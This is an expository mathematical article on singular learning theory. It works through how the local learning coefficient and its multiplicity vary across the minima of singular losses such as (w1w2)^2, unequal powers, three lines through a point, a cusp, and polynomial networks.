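# How the Local Learning Coefficient Varies Across the Minima of One Singular Loss

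## What does the local learning coefficient measure at a single minimum?

The local learning coefficient describes how much a statistical model's parameters can change around one of its minima while the loss stays low. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameters make identical predictions. The coefficient can differ between parameters that reach the same lowest loss, because the loss may rise quickly around one and very slowly around another.

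### The population loss and its zero-loss set

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of the parameter w, which is a list of d real numbers. In a neural network, w holds the weights. Suppose the data come from a true distribution q(x), and suppose the model matches it exactly for at least one w. The population loss is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model:

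K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx

K is never negative, and it is zero exactly when p(x|w) and q(x) are the same distribution. For a network that predicts a number with Gaussian noise of fixed size, K is proportional to the average squared difference between the network's output and the true function. The parameters with K(w) = 0 form the zero-loss set W₀.

Classical statistics deals mostly with regular models, where W₀ is a single point and K curves upward from it in every direction. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks usually fail both. If a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output, so a whole line or plane of parameters gives the same function. W₀ is then made of curves and surfaces, which may cross, as the two axes do for the product loss (w₁w₂)². Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities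 in Learning Theory*, lists Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks and Boltzmann machines as singular too. All of these models are used to recover hidden variables or structure from data.

### Volume near a minimum

Pick a point w* in W₀ and a small closed ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where K is at most ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined the coefficient λ(w*) and the multiplicity m(w*) by the rate at which this volume shrinks. As ε goes to zero,

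V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0, where λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive integer. Watanabe had already proved the law for the parameter space as a whole. The new step was to apply it to one neighbourhood at a time, together with a method for estimating λ by sampling near a trained network.

Two one-variable models show the exponent at work. If the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean w, and the true mean is 0, then K = w²/2. If the mean is w² instead, K = w⁴/2. The factor ½ only changes c, so drop it:

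- For K = w², the condition K ≤ ε holds on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- For K = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

Both have m = 1. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the intervals are 0.0002 and 0.02 long, so the second is 100 times longer, and this ratio grows as ε falls. A smaller λ therefore means more volume at low loss. If two minima have the same λ, the log factor gives more volume to the one with the larger m, because −log ε grows without limit as ε falls. A minimum is *more degenerate* than another if it has a smaller λ, or the same λ and a larger m.

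Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, describe λ as the extra information, in bits, needed to halve an error that is already small. Reducing the error from ε to ε/2 divides the volume by about 2^λ, which requires λ more bits of precision. This is half a bit for K = w² and a quarter of a bit for K = w⁴.

The coefficient depends on the true distribution as well as on the model. When the model is a normal distribution with mean w² and the true mean is 0, λ = 1/4 at the minimum w = 0. If the true mean is 1 instead, K = (w² − 1)²/2, which vanishes at w = 1 and w = −1 and is roughly quadratic near each, so λ = 1/2 at both.

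### The zeta function and the monomial rule

Measuring volumes directly gets hard in more than a few dimensions. Watanabe's theory, set out in the 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, works instead with an integral, which is the subject of the chapter *Zeta function and singular integral* (2009). The zeta function of K near w* is

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z dw

taken over the same small ball. The integral converges when z has a positive real part. The resulting function extends to the whole complex plane except for isolated poles, points where it blows up like 1/(z − z₀)^r for some whole number r, the order of the pole. All the poles are negative rational numbers. The largest is −λ, and its order is m.

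For K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, the integral is 2/(2z + 1), with a pole at −1/2. For K = w⁴ it is 2/(4z + 1), with a pole at −1/4. The poles give the same exponents as before, and this holds in general. If v(t) is the derivative of V(t), then slicing the ball by the value t of the loss gives ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt. A density v(t) = t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1) on the interval from 0 to 1 integrates to (m−1)!/(z + λ)^m, so the power of t fixes the position of the pole and the power of the logarithm fixes its order. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, uses this correspondence in reverse to derive the volume law from the poles. The smaller poles affect only the corrections to this law. According to *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026), V(ε) has a complete expansion whose exponents come from the poles of the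 zeta function.

We can avoid complex numbers here by setting z = −s with s > 0. The integral of 1/K^s is finite for s < λ and infinite for s ≥ λ. So λ measures how severely 1/K blows up at the minimum, and at a very flat minimum the integral becomes infinite at a smaller s.

One family of losses needs no further work. Suppose that in some coordinates K is a monomial,

K = w₁^(k₁) w₂^(k₂) ⋯ w_d^(k_d),

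and that the volume element carries a factor |w₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |w_d|^(h_d), which typically comes from an earlier change of variables. The integral then splits into one-variable pieces. On the interval from 0 to 1 the piece for wᵢ is ∫ wᵢ^(kᵢz + hᵢ) dwᵢ = 1/(kᵢz + hᵢ + 1), with a pole at −(hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ. Hence the monomial rule, which Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, states in this form:

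- λ is the smallest of the ratios (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ.
- m is the number of indices i that attain this smallest ratio.

A variable with kᵢ = 0 produces no pole, and its ratio counts as infinite.

For K = w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin with no volume factor, the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1, and w₁ does not affect the exponent. Adding a volume factor |w₂| raises the second ratio to (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, equal to the first. The zeta function is then proportional to 1/(2z + 1)², which has a pole of order two, so λ = 1/2, m = 2, and the volume law gains a factor of −log ε.

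Conventions differ in ways that can easily cost a factor of two. Watanabe writes the exponents of K as 2kᵢ, so the ratios become (hᵢ + 1)/(2kᵢ). Lin integrates K^(−z) and looks for the smallest positive pole. In the fact sheet *Useful Facts about RLCT* (2012), also by Lin, the threshold of a set of functions whose squares add up to K is 2λ rather than λ. (RLCT stands for real log canonical threshold, the algebraic geometers' name for λ.)

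### Why a monomial form always exists

Most losses are not monomials, but a change of variables w = g(u), called a resolution of singularities, can put them in nearly that form. In each of finitely many coordinate patches, it turns K into a monomial times a factor that never vanishes. The map g is one-to-one away from W₀, but it may collapse whole curves or surfaces onto a single point of W₀, and this collapsing produces the volume factor. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such a map exists near every zero of a non-constant real analytic function, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point. Many different maps resolve the same K, and all of them give the same λ and m. Since the exponents are whole numbers, λ is rational.

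For example, with the loss K = x² + y⁴, substituting x = sy² and keeping y gives K = y⁴(s² + 1), and the area element dx dy becomes y² ds dy. The factor s² + 1 is never zero, so it doesn't affect the poles, and the monomial rule with k = 4 and h = 2 gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. This patch leaves out the region where x is large compared with y², but the patches that cover the rest contribute only the ratios 3/4 and 1, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. This matches a direct estimate of the area. The region with loss below ε is about ε^(1/2) wide in x and about ε^(1/4) wide in y, so its area shrinks like ε^(3/4).

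When K is a sum of two losses in separate variables, their coefficients add, as in this example, where the total is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. When K is a product of two losses in separate variables, its coefficient is the smaller of the two, and if the two are equal, their multiplicities add.

Hironaka's theorem requires K to be analytic, which limits its use for modern networks. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) note in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that tanh and sigmoid activations are analytic but ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), is not. The theorem therefore does not by itself establish that λ exists for a ReLU network.

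### What can change without changing λ

The radius of the "small ball" in the definition does not matter once it is small enough. Muta and Imaizumi argue that a smaller ball contains less volume, so shrinking the ball can only raise λ or leave it unchanged. Because the resolution gives only finitely many candidate values, λ must eventually stop changing as the ball shrinks. If the ball is too large, it may include a more degenerate minimum nearby, whose volume then determines the exponent.

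λ and m also do not depend on the choice of coordinates, provided that the change between coordinates is smooth with a smooth inverse. Such a change multiplies small volumes near w* by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which can alter c but not λ or m. For example, if w is measured in units ten times smaller, the interval for K = w² becomes ten times longer at every ε, but λ is still 1/2. Lau and colleagues give this as an advantage over measures of flatness based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose entries change when one rescales a network's weights without changing its function. For the same reason, one can replace K with any simpler function that lies between two positive constant multiples of K, and most hand calculations of λ start with that step.

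Bayesian statistics weights the volume by the prior density φ(w). If the prior is continuous and positive at w*, it again contributes only a factor between two positive constants, so it doesn't affect λ or m. This result depends on the prior being positive at w*. Jeffreys' prior, a standard default built from the Fisher information matrix, is zero at singular points, and Watanabe notes that with this prior λ is at least d/2 in singular models.

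The point w* should also lie in the interior of the allowed region, because at the edge the exponent can depend on the shape of the boundary. For the function xy² at the origin, Lin computes an exponent of 2/3 over a thin wedge where x ≤ y and 1/2 over one where y ≤ x.

### The regular case and the free energy

At a minimum of a regular model, K is close to a positive definite quadratic form, so the set K ≤ ε is nearly an ellipsoid. Its d axes each shrink like ε^(1/2), so its volume shrinks like ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. The loss's curvature affects only the constant c, so λ is the same for sharp and shallow quadratic bowls. Kurumadani (2024) notes in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* that λ is at most d/2 in a singular model wherever the prior is positive. Twice λ thus acts as an effective number of parameters, though it need not be an integer and is 1.5 for x²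 + y⁴, for example.

The statistical use of λ comes through the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian model assigns to the observed data after averaging over its parameters. A lower free energy means a better-supported model. Let Lₙ(w) be the average negative log-likelihood of n observations. The local version of the free energy averages over the ball B around w* only, and it satisfies

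−log ∫_B exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw = n Lₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term of bounded size.

Roughly, the second and third terms come from the prior weight of the parameters that the data can hardly distinguish from w*. After n observations, these are the parameters with K below about 1/n. Their prior weight is about V(1/n), or n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm gives the two terms. In a regular model, the λ log n term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models of different sizes. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved the asymptotic law for the full parameter space. The local derivation by Lau and colleagues also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as every other minimum in the ball, which is always true if the ball is small enough.

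### From one minimum to the whole set

Over the full parameter space, the exponent of the volume law is the global learning coefficient, which equals the smallest local coefficient on W₀. If the parameter region is compact, finitely many small balls cover W₀, and their volumes add up to the total within a constant factor. For small ε, the ball with the smallest λ contributes the most volume. If several balls tie for the smallest λ, the one with the largest m contributes the most. Any single local coefficient is therefore only an upper bound on the global one. Kurumadani stresses that two points with K = 0 may have different coefficients, so finding the global value means examining every point of W₀.

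The difference is visible even with one variable. The online introduction *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* uses an example like K = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴. Near w = −1, the second factor is close to 16 and K behaves like a square, so λ = 1/2. Near w = 1, the first factor is close to 4 and K behaves like a fourth power, so λ = 1/4, which is also the global coefficient. The interval around 1 where K < 10⁻⁸ is about 280 times as long as the one around −1, although K is zero at both points.

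## How do the values differ across the minima of (w₁·w₂)² and its variants?

A network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no activation function models y as w₂w₁x plus Gaussian noise. If the true function is zero, the population loss is a constant times K = (w₁w₂)², and the zero-loss set W₀ consists of the two coordinate axes. W₀ is connected and all its parameters give the same function, but the volume law at the origin differs from the law at every other point of W₀.

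### The product loss

At a point (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, w₁ stays close to a throughout a small ball, so K behaves like a²w₂². That is a square in one variable, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. By symmetry the other axis has the same values. At the origin K is already a monomial with both exponents equal to 2. Both ratios in the monomial rule are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. **The coefficient λ is therefore 1/2 at every minimum of this loss, and only the multiplicity changes.**

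The areas confirm this. In the square [−1, 1]², the condition K ≤ ε means |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε. In the quarter where both weights are positive, w₂ can go up to 1 as long as w₁ ≤ √ε, and up to √ε/w₁ after that. That quarter contributes √ε + ∫ √ε/w₁ dw₁, with the integral running from √ε to 1. The four quarters together give

V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

In a square of side 1/2 centred at the axis point (3/4, 0), the low-loss region for small ε is a strip of half-width √ε/w₁, with w₁ between 1/2 and 1. Its area is 2 log 2 · √ε, or about 1.39√ε, with no factor of log ε. In a square of the same size centred at the origin, the low-loss region has area 4√ε (1 + log(1/(16√ε))).

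| ε | Area near (3/4, 0) | Area near the origin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0139 | 0.113 | 8 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000139 | 0.00298 | 21 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.39 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.66 × 10⁻⁷ | 48 |

The ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, but only logarithmically. We can see why by dividing the w₁ axis into bands from 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4 and so on. Each band is half as long as the one before, but its low-loss strip is twice as wide, so every band contributes the same area. About ½ log₂(1/ε) bands fit before w₁ falls to √ε, or about 13 at ε = 10⁻⁸. A small ball around an axis point covers only a fixed number of bands, however small ε is.

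The logarithm also makes the exponent hard to estimate from areas. For the full square, the slope of log V against log ε is 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 at 10⁻⁸, and it reaches 0.49 only when ε is about 10⁻⁴³. Anyone who fitted a plain power law would wrongly conclude that λ is smaller at the origin.

The extra multiplicity at the origin lowers the free energy by only log log n, about 2.6 for a million observations. Gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant on this loss, so it reaches the origin only from starting points with |w₁| = |w₂|.

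### Unequal powers

Giving the two factors different powers is enough to make λ itself vary. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, considers a network with one hidden unit whose activation raises its input to the power r. The network computes b(ax)^r, where a is the input weight and b the output weight. If the true function is zero, K is proportional to b²a^(2r). With r = 2, w₁ = b and w₂ = a, this is the loss K = w₁²w₂⁴ up to a constant factor.

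- Where w₁ = 0 and w₂ ≠ 0, K behaves like w₁², so λ = 1/2.
- Where w₂ = 0 and w₁ ≠ 0, K behaves like w₂⁴, so λ = 1/4.
- At the origin λ = 1/4 and m = 1, as in the earlier example of the monomial rule.

A zero input weight gives a more degenerate minimum than a zero output weight, although either one switches the unit off. The origin has the same pair (1/4, 1) as the rest of the axis w₂ = 0, so an intersection need not be more degenerate than every branch that passes through it.

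The low-loss region in [−1, 1]² has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). Along the axis w₂ = 0, its half-width is (√ε/|w₁|)^(1/2), so halving w₁ widens it only by a factor of √2, while the band becomes half as long. The areas of successive bands therefore shrink geometrically toward the origin and have a finite sum, so there is again no logarithm. The other axis, with its exponent of 1/2, affects only the correction term. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the area is 0.080, about 19 times that of the product loss.

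For general r, Graziani finds that the global pair is (1/(2r), 1) when the true function is zero, and that λ = 1/2 for every nonzero true function realised in the interior of the parameter region. The value 1/2 agrees with a formula that Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derive for networks with squared activations in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Their assumptions include that every hidden unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights. Graziani also notes that the functions this network can compute form a straight line, with nothing singular about the zero function. The drop in λ therefore comes entirely from how the weights map to functions.

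This loss is also a counterexample to Lin's conjecture that each connected piece of parameter space with constant λ and m also has constant order. The order of K at a point is the lowest degree of any nonzero term in its Taylor series there. On the axis w₂ = 0, λ = 1/4 and m = 1 at every point, but the order is 6 at the origin and 4 everywhere else.

### Three factors in three variables

The loss K = (w₁w₂w₃)² arises from a chain of three linear layers of width one, again with zero as the true function. The loss is zero on the three coordinate planes. Near any minimum, the nonzero factors act as constants, and each zero factor contributes a ratio of 1/2. So λ = 1/2 at every minimum, and m is the number of zero factors, which is 1 on a plane away from the other two, 2 on a coordinate axis away from the origin, and 3 at the origin.

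With ℓ = ½ log(1/ε), the near-optimal parameters in the cube [−1, 1]³ have volume 8√ε (1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2). The ℓ² term corresponds to the factor (−log ε)^(m−1) in the volume law, with m = 3. At ε = 10⁻⁸, this volume is 0.53% of the cube, compared with 0.10% of the square for the two-factor loss and 0.01% of the interval [−1, 1] for K = w₁². Each extra factor makes near-optimal parameters several times more common at this ε, while the exponent of ε stays at 1/2.

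### Three lines through one point

The loss K = (w₁w₂(w₁ + w₂))² has three factors in two variables and vanishes on three lines through the origin. Away from the origin, exactly one factor is zero at each point on these lines, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. At the origin, K is not a monomial because two variables cannot serve as three independent coordinates, so we use a blow-up there.

A blow-up of the origin replaces that single point with a curve that has one point for each direction through it. In coordinates, set w₁ = u and w₂ = us, so that s is the slope. The area element dw₁ dw₂ becomes |u| du ds, and the loss becomes

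K = u² · (us)² · (u + us)² = u⁶ s² (1 + s)².

The three lines have different slopes, so they no longer meet. The line w₂ = 0 is at s = 0 and the line w₁ + w₂ = 0 is at s = −1. The line w₁ = 0 is vertical, so it appears in a second patch with w₂ = v and w₁ = vt, where K = v⁶t²(1 + t)² has the same form. The monomial rule now applies at every point of the new curve. The variable u has exponent 6 and volume exponent 1, so its ratio is (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. Each line has ratio 1/2. The smallest ratio is 1/3, and only one variable attains it, so λ = 1/3 and m = 1.

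The same substitution turns the product loss into K = u⁴s², with the factor |u|. The ratio for u is 2/4 = 1/2, the same as the ratio for each line, so λ is still 1/2 and m is still 2. With k distinct lines, the ratio for u is 2/(2k) = 1/k, so λ falls below 1/2 only when there are at least three lines.

Scaling gives an independent check. Multiplying both weights by c multiplies K by c⁶, so the region K ≤ ε is a copy of the region K ≤ 1 shrunk by ε^(1/6) in each direction. The region K ≤ 1 has finite area, about 15.9, so the area of K ≤ ε shrinks like ε^(1/3). The area is finite even though the region has arms that run to infinity along the three lines, because their width falls like 1/r² at distance r. For the product loss, the arms narrow only like 1/r, so their area is infinite, and cutting them off at the edge of the square produces the logarithm. In [−1, 1]² at ε = 10⁻⁸, the low-loss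 area is about 0.033 for three lines and 0.0041 for two.

Algebraic geometers know these values from the complex version of the threshold. Mustaţă (2011), in *IMPANGA Lecture Notes on Log Canonical Thresholds*, uses one blow-up to show that a homogeneous polynomial of degree d in n variables, singular only at the origin, has threshold min(1, n/d). For three lines through the origin in the plane, n = 2 and d = 3, so the threshold is 2/3. Squaring the polynomial halves the threshold to 1/3.

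Complex values do not always carry over to real losses. *On Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Saito, 2007) shows that the real threshold takes the minimum only over surfaces of the resolution that contain real points, so it can be larger than the complex one. For w₁² + w₂² + w₃², the complex threshold is 1 and the real one is 3/2, which is the correct λ for a regular model with three parameters. In the three-line and cusp examples, every curve in the resolution has real points, so the real and complex values agree.

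### The cusp

The loss can also be more degenerate at a point that only one curve passes through. The zero-loss set of K = (w₁² − w₂³)² is a curve with a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. Elsewhere on the curve, w₁² − w₂³ has a nonzero gradient, so it can serve as a coordinate. K is its square, which gives λ = 1/2. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) use the same argument to determine λ at all but finitely many points of any two-parameter polynomial loss in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*.

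At the origin, one blow-up is not enough, because the curve is still tangent to the new one afterwards. Three are needed:

1. Set w₁ = sw₂. Then K = w₂⁴(w₂ − s²)², with area factor |w₂|. The cusp has become the parabola w₂ = s², which touches the line w₂ = 0 without crossing it.
2. Set w₂ = ts. Then K = t⁴s⁶(t − s)², with area factor |t|s². The tangency is gone, but the lines t = 0, s = 0 and t = s all meet at one point.
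3. Set t = sα. Then K = s¹²α⁴(α − 1)², with area factor s⁴|α|, and the three lines are separate.

The ratio for s is (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12. The ratios for α and α − 1 are both 1/2, and the remaining patches add no other values, so λ = 5/12 and m = 1 at the cusp. A string-theory paper, *Distribution of Flux Vacua around Singular Points in Calabi-Yau Moduli Space*, writes out the same three steps for the curve a³ = b². *The minimal log discrepancy* gives the threshold of w₁² − w₂³ before squaring as 5/6, which is the sum of the reciprocals of the two exponents, 1/2 + 1/3.

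A shortcut avoids the blow-ups. Expanding K gives terms in w₁⁴, w₁²w₂³ and w₂⁶, whose exponent pairs (4, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 6) lie on one straight line. That line crosses the diagonal at (12/5, 12/5), and the rule gives the reciprocal, 5/12. The rule needs a condition, because for (w₁ + w₂)² it would give 1 when the correct value is 1/2. Lin's version requires the polynomial formed from the terms on the line to have no singular points off the axes. This holds for w₁² − w₂³ but fails for its square, so under Lin's condition one has to compute 5/6 for w₁² − w₂³ and then halve it. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues use a weaker condition, which allows repeated roots as long as no root has multiplicity above the crossing value. Here the multiplicity is 2, which is below 12/5, so the rule applies to K directly.

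A smaller λ does not guarantee a larger low-loss area at a given ε. In the square [−1, 1]², the area for the cusp is about 8.0ε^(5/12) − 4ε^(1/2). At ε = 10⁻⁸ this is 0.0033, compared with 0.0041 for the product loss, which has a larger λ but also a logarithmic factor. The two areas are equal near ε = 10⁻¹⁰, and below that the cusp has the larger area.

### What changes m and what changes λ

| Loss | Point | λ | m |
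|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁w₂)² | on one axis only | 1/2 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂)² | origin | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | w₁ = 0, w₂ ≠ 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | w₂ = 0, w₁ ≠ 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | origin | 1/4 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂w₃)² | one factor zero | 1/2 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂w₃)² | two factors zero | 1/2 | 2 |
| (w₁w₂w₃)² | all three factors zero | 1/2 | 3 |
| (w₁w₂(w₁ + w₂))² | on one line only | 1/2 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂(w₁ + w₂))² | origin | 1/3 | 1 |
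| (w₁² − w₂³)² | on the curve, not at the origin | 1/2 | 1 |
| (w₁² − w₂³)² | origin | 5/12 | 1 |

When the branches of W₀ cross like coordinate axes or planes, K is a monomial at the crossing, and λ there is the smallest value among the branches. If several branches tie for that value, m is the number that tie, as in the product losses. If the branches have different powers, as in w₁²w₂⁴, λ differs from branch to branch, but it is no lower at the crossing than on the branch with the smallest λ.

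For λ to fall below its value on every branch, a blow-up has to produce a ratio smaller than all of theirs. Blowing up a point in n variables where K has order k gives the ratio n/k, so λ there is at most n/k. The triple product and the three lines both have order 6 at the origin. The triple product has three variables, so its ratio is 3/6 = 1/2, the same as on its branches, while the three lines have two variables and a lower ratio of 2/6 = 1/3. λ can still drop when the first blow-up doesn't give a lower ratio. The cusp and the product loss both have order 4 in two variables, so the first blow-up gives 2/4 = 1/2 for each, and the cusp's lower value appears only at the third blow-up.

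Some singular points that don't look like crossing planes also leave λ unchanged. Mustaţă gives the example of x³ + y³ + z³, which is singular at the origin but has threshold 1 there, the same as at a smooth point. *Measuring Singularities with Frobenius* (2013) notes that many different singularities share this value. For the loss (w₁³ + w₂³ + w₃³)², one blow-up gives a ratio of 3/6 for the origin and 1/2 for the surface. So λ is 1/2 everywhere on this surface, and m rises from 1 to 2 at the origin, as it does for two crossing lines.

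## When is the coefficient simply half the codimension?

At most minima of the losses above, W₀ is a smooth curve or surface with one dimension fewer than the parameter space. Where K also grows like the square of the distance from W₀, λ is 1/2. More generally, let C be the codimension of W₀ near a minimum, which is the number of parameters minus the dimension of W₀ there. If W₀ is smooth near that minimum and K grows quadratically in every direction that leaves W₀, the minimum is a *Morse–Bott point*, and λ = C/2 with m = 1.

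### The Hessian test

We can recognise a Morse–Bott point from the Hessian of K. Every point of W₀ is a minimum, so the gradient of K is zero on W₀. The Hessian therefore sends each direction tangent to W₀ to zero, and its rank is at most C. A smooth point of W₀ is Morse–Bott exactly when the rank equals C.

To see why λ is then C/2, choose coordinates (x, y) in which W₀ is the set x = 0. Here x has C entries that measure the departure from W₀, and y holds the position along it. Since K and its gradient vanish at x = 0, Taylor's theorem gives

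K = Σ Aᵢⱼ(x, y) xᵢxⱼ,

where the matrix A at x = 0 is half the Hessian in the x directions. At a Morse–Bott point this matrix is positive definite, and by continuity its eigenvalues stay between two positive constants α and β in a small ball. Hence α|x|² ≤ K ≤ β|x|². The region K ≤ ε then lies between two tubes around W₀ with radii √(ε/β) and √(ε/α). The volume of a thin tube is proportional to its radius to the power C, so the region's volume shrinks like ε^(C/2) without a logarithm.

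If the true function for the earlier one-unit linear network w₂w₁x is x instead of zero, the loss is proportional to K = (w₁w₂ − 1)², and W₀ is a hyperbola. Setting u = w₁ − 1/w₂ and v = w₂ turns K into u²v², with v ≠ 0 near the hyperbola, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every minimum. Kurumadani (2024) uses the same substitution in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* to straighten the hyperbola of a logistic model. The curvature varies along the hyperbola, since the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian at (a, 1/a) is 2(a² + 1/a²), which is 4 at a = 1 and about 200 at a = 10. The low-loss strip is therefore about one-seventh as wide at a = 10 as at a = 1, but λ is the same at both points.

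For a statistical model, the test needs only the first derivatives of the log-likelihood. Kurumadani shows, in work on semi-regular models, that the Hessian of K at an optimal parameter equals the Fisher information matrix. The Hessian's rank is therefore the number of those derivatives that are linearly independent as functions of the data.

### Half the codimension as an upper bound

Even where the test fails, λ ≤ C/2 at every minimum. *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) lists this among the basic properties of λ. It follows from half of the argument above. Because K is never negative, it has no linear term at a minimum, so it rises at most like the square of the distance from W₀. The region K ≤ ε therefore contains a tube around W₀ whose radius is a constant times √ε, so its volume is at least a constant times ε^(C/2). If W₀ is not smooth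 at the point, the same argument works with a tube around a nearby smooth piece of the highest dimension. The bound requires K ≥ 0. For example, the function x on the real line vanishes on a set of codimension 1, but its exponent is 1 rather than 1/2.

λ can differ from half the codimension even when W₀ is smooth. With two parameters and K = w₂⁴, the zero-loss set is the line w₂ = 0. Half its codimension is 1/2, but λ is 1/4. The Hessian is zero along the whole line.

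When the Hessian test fails, λ can still equal C/2, or it can be smaller. At the origin of (w₁w₂)², the Hessian is zero and W₀ crosses itself, yet λ is still 1/2, half the codimension, and only m changes. For deep linear networks, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that the global coefficient is half the codimension of W₀, measured at its highest-dimensional pieces. They expect the local version to hold at every minimum but do not prove it. The test can also fail without a crossing. The loss K = w₂²(w₁² + w₂²) vanishes only on the line w₂ = 0, where its Hessian has rank 1 except at the origin, where the rank is 0. One blow-up of the origin gives the ratio 2/4, which equals the line's ratio of 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 there.

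### The constant-rank argument

For regression models, we can often find Morse–Bott points without first calculating W₀. Let Φ(w) be the list of numbers that determines the function a network computes, such as the coefficients of a polynomial, and let u₀ be the corresponding list for the true function. With Gaussian noise and sufficiently varied inputs, K lies between two positive multiples of ‖Φ(w) − u₀‖². The derivative of Φ at w is a matrix whose rank is the number of independent ways small changes in w can change the function. Let k be its largest rank over parameter space, and suppose it has rank k at some minimum w.

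1. A small change of w cannot lower the rank, and no point has a rank above k. The rank is therefore k throughout a small ball.
2. By the constant-rank theorem of calculus, there are new coordinates for the parameters and for the functions in which Φ − u₀ becomes (x₁, …, x_k, 0, …, 0).
3. These coordinate changes stretch small distances only by bounded factors, so K lies between two positive multiples of x₁² + … + x_k². Hence λ = k/2 and m = 1.

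Near a minimum of maximal rank, W₀ is smooth with codimension k. Since k depends on the network and not on the true function, λ is the same at all such minima, even for different true functions.

Sometimes the coefficient is half the codimension at every point of W₀. Kurumadani considers a linear network with one input, two hidden units and two outputs, for which Φ consists of two numbers. If the true function is nonzero, at least one hidden unit must have a nonzero incoming weight, so changing the outgoing weights alone can move the two outputs in any direction. The rank is therefore 2 and λ = 1 everywhere on W₀.

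In Graziani's one-unit network with a power activation, the rank does drop. The network computes Φ(a, b) = b·a^p·x^p, where the power p is at least 2. The derivative of the coefficient ba^p with respect to (a, b) is (pba^(p−1), a^p), which has rank 1 if a ≠ 0 and rank 0 if a = 0. The constant-rank argument therefore gives λ = 1/2 at every minimum with a ≠ 0, including those where b = 0 and the network computes the zero function. The argument fails on the line a = 0, where λ falls to 1/(2p). A network with a = 0 computes the zero function, so the rank never drops at a minimum when the true function is nonzero.

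### Polynomial networks

Graziani extends this argument to polynomial networks of any depth, in which each activation raises its input to a fixed power p. These networks have continuous symmetries, because multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by t and dividing its outgoing weights by t^p leaves the function unchanged. Here d is now the number of parameters minus the dimension of this symmetry group. The theorems concern *full* parameters, which exclude networks with inactive or redundant hidden units. At a full parameter, the rank of the derivative of Φ is at most d, and the parameter is *good* if the rank equals d.

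At a good parameter inside the allowed region, λ = d/2 and m = 1. At a full parameter where the rank drops to r < d, Graziani proves

λ ≤ (d + r)/4 < d/2.

This bound comes from counting directions. Removing the symmetries leaves d coordinates. Of these, r change the function to first order, so K grows like their squares and each contributes 1/2 to λ. The other d − r change the function only to second order or higher, so K grows at most like their fourth powers and each contributes at most 1/4. So λ is at most r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4.

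For example, a network with three inputs, two hidden units with cubic activations and two outputs has ten weights and two rescaling symmetries, so d = 8, and λ = 4 at every good parameter. In this network every full parameter is good. Graziani shows the same for all networks with one hidden layer if the power is at least 3 and there are at least as many inputs as hidden units and at least as many hidden units as outputs. For squared activations, the result requires equal numbers of hidden units and outputs. For deeper networks, Graziani assumes a very large power. With two hidden layers of width 3, it has to exceed 324, so the result has little direct bearing on networks in use.

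The set of functions that a network can compute may have singular points of its own. Graziani finds that λ drops at these points only if the derivative of Φ loses rank. Two curves in the plane illustrate this, each with a single parameter t and Gaussian noise around the point Φ(t).

- The curve Φ(t) = (t² − 1, t³ − t) passes through the origin twice, at t = 1 and t = −1. If the origin is the truth, K is proportional to (t² − 1)²(1 + t²). This is quadratic near each of the two parameters, so λ = 1/2, as at every other point of the curve.
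- The curve Φ(t) = (t², t³) has a sharp point at the origin, where its derivative is zero. K is then proportional to t⁴ + t⁶, so λ = 1/4, which equals the bound (d + r)/4 for d = 1 and r = 0.

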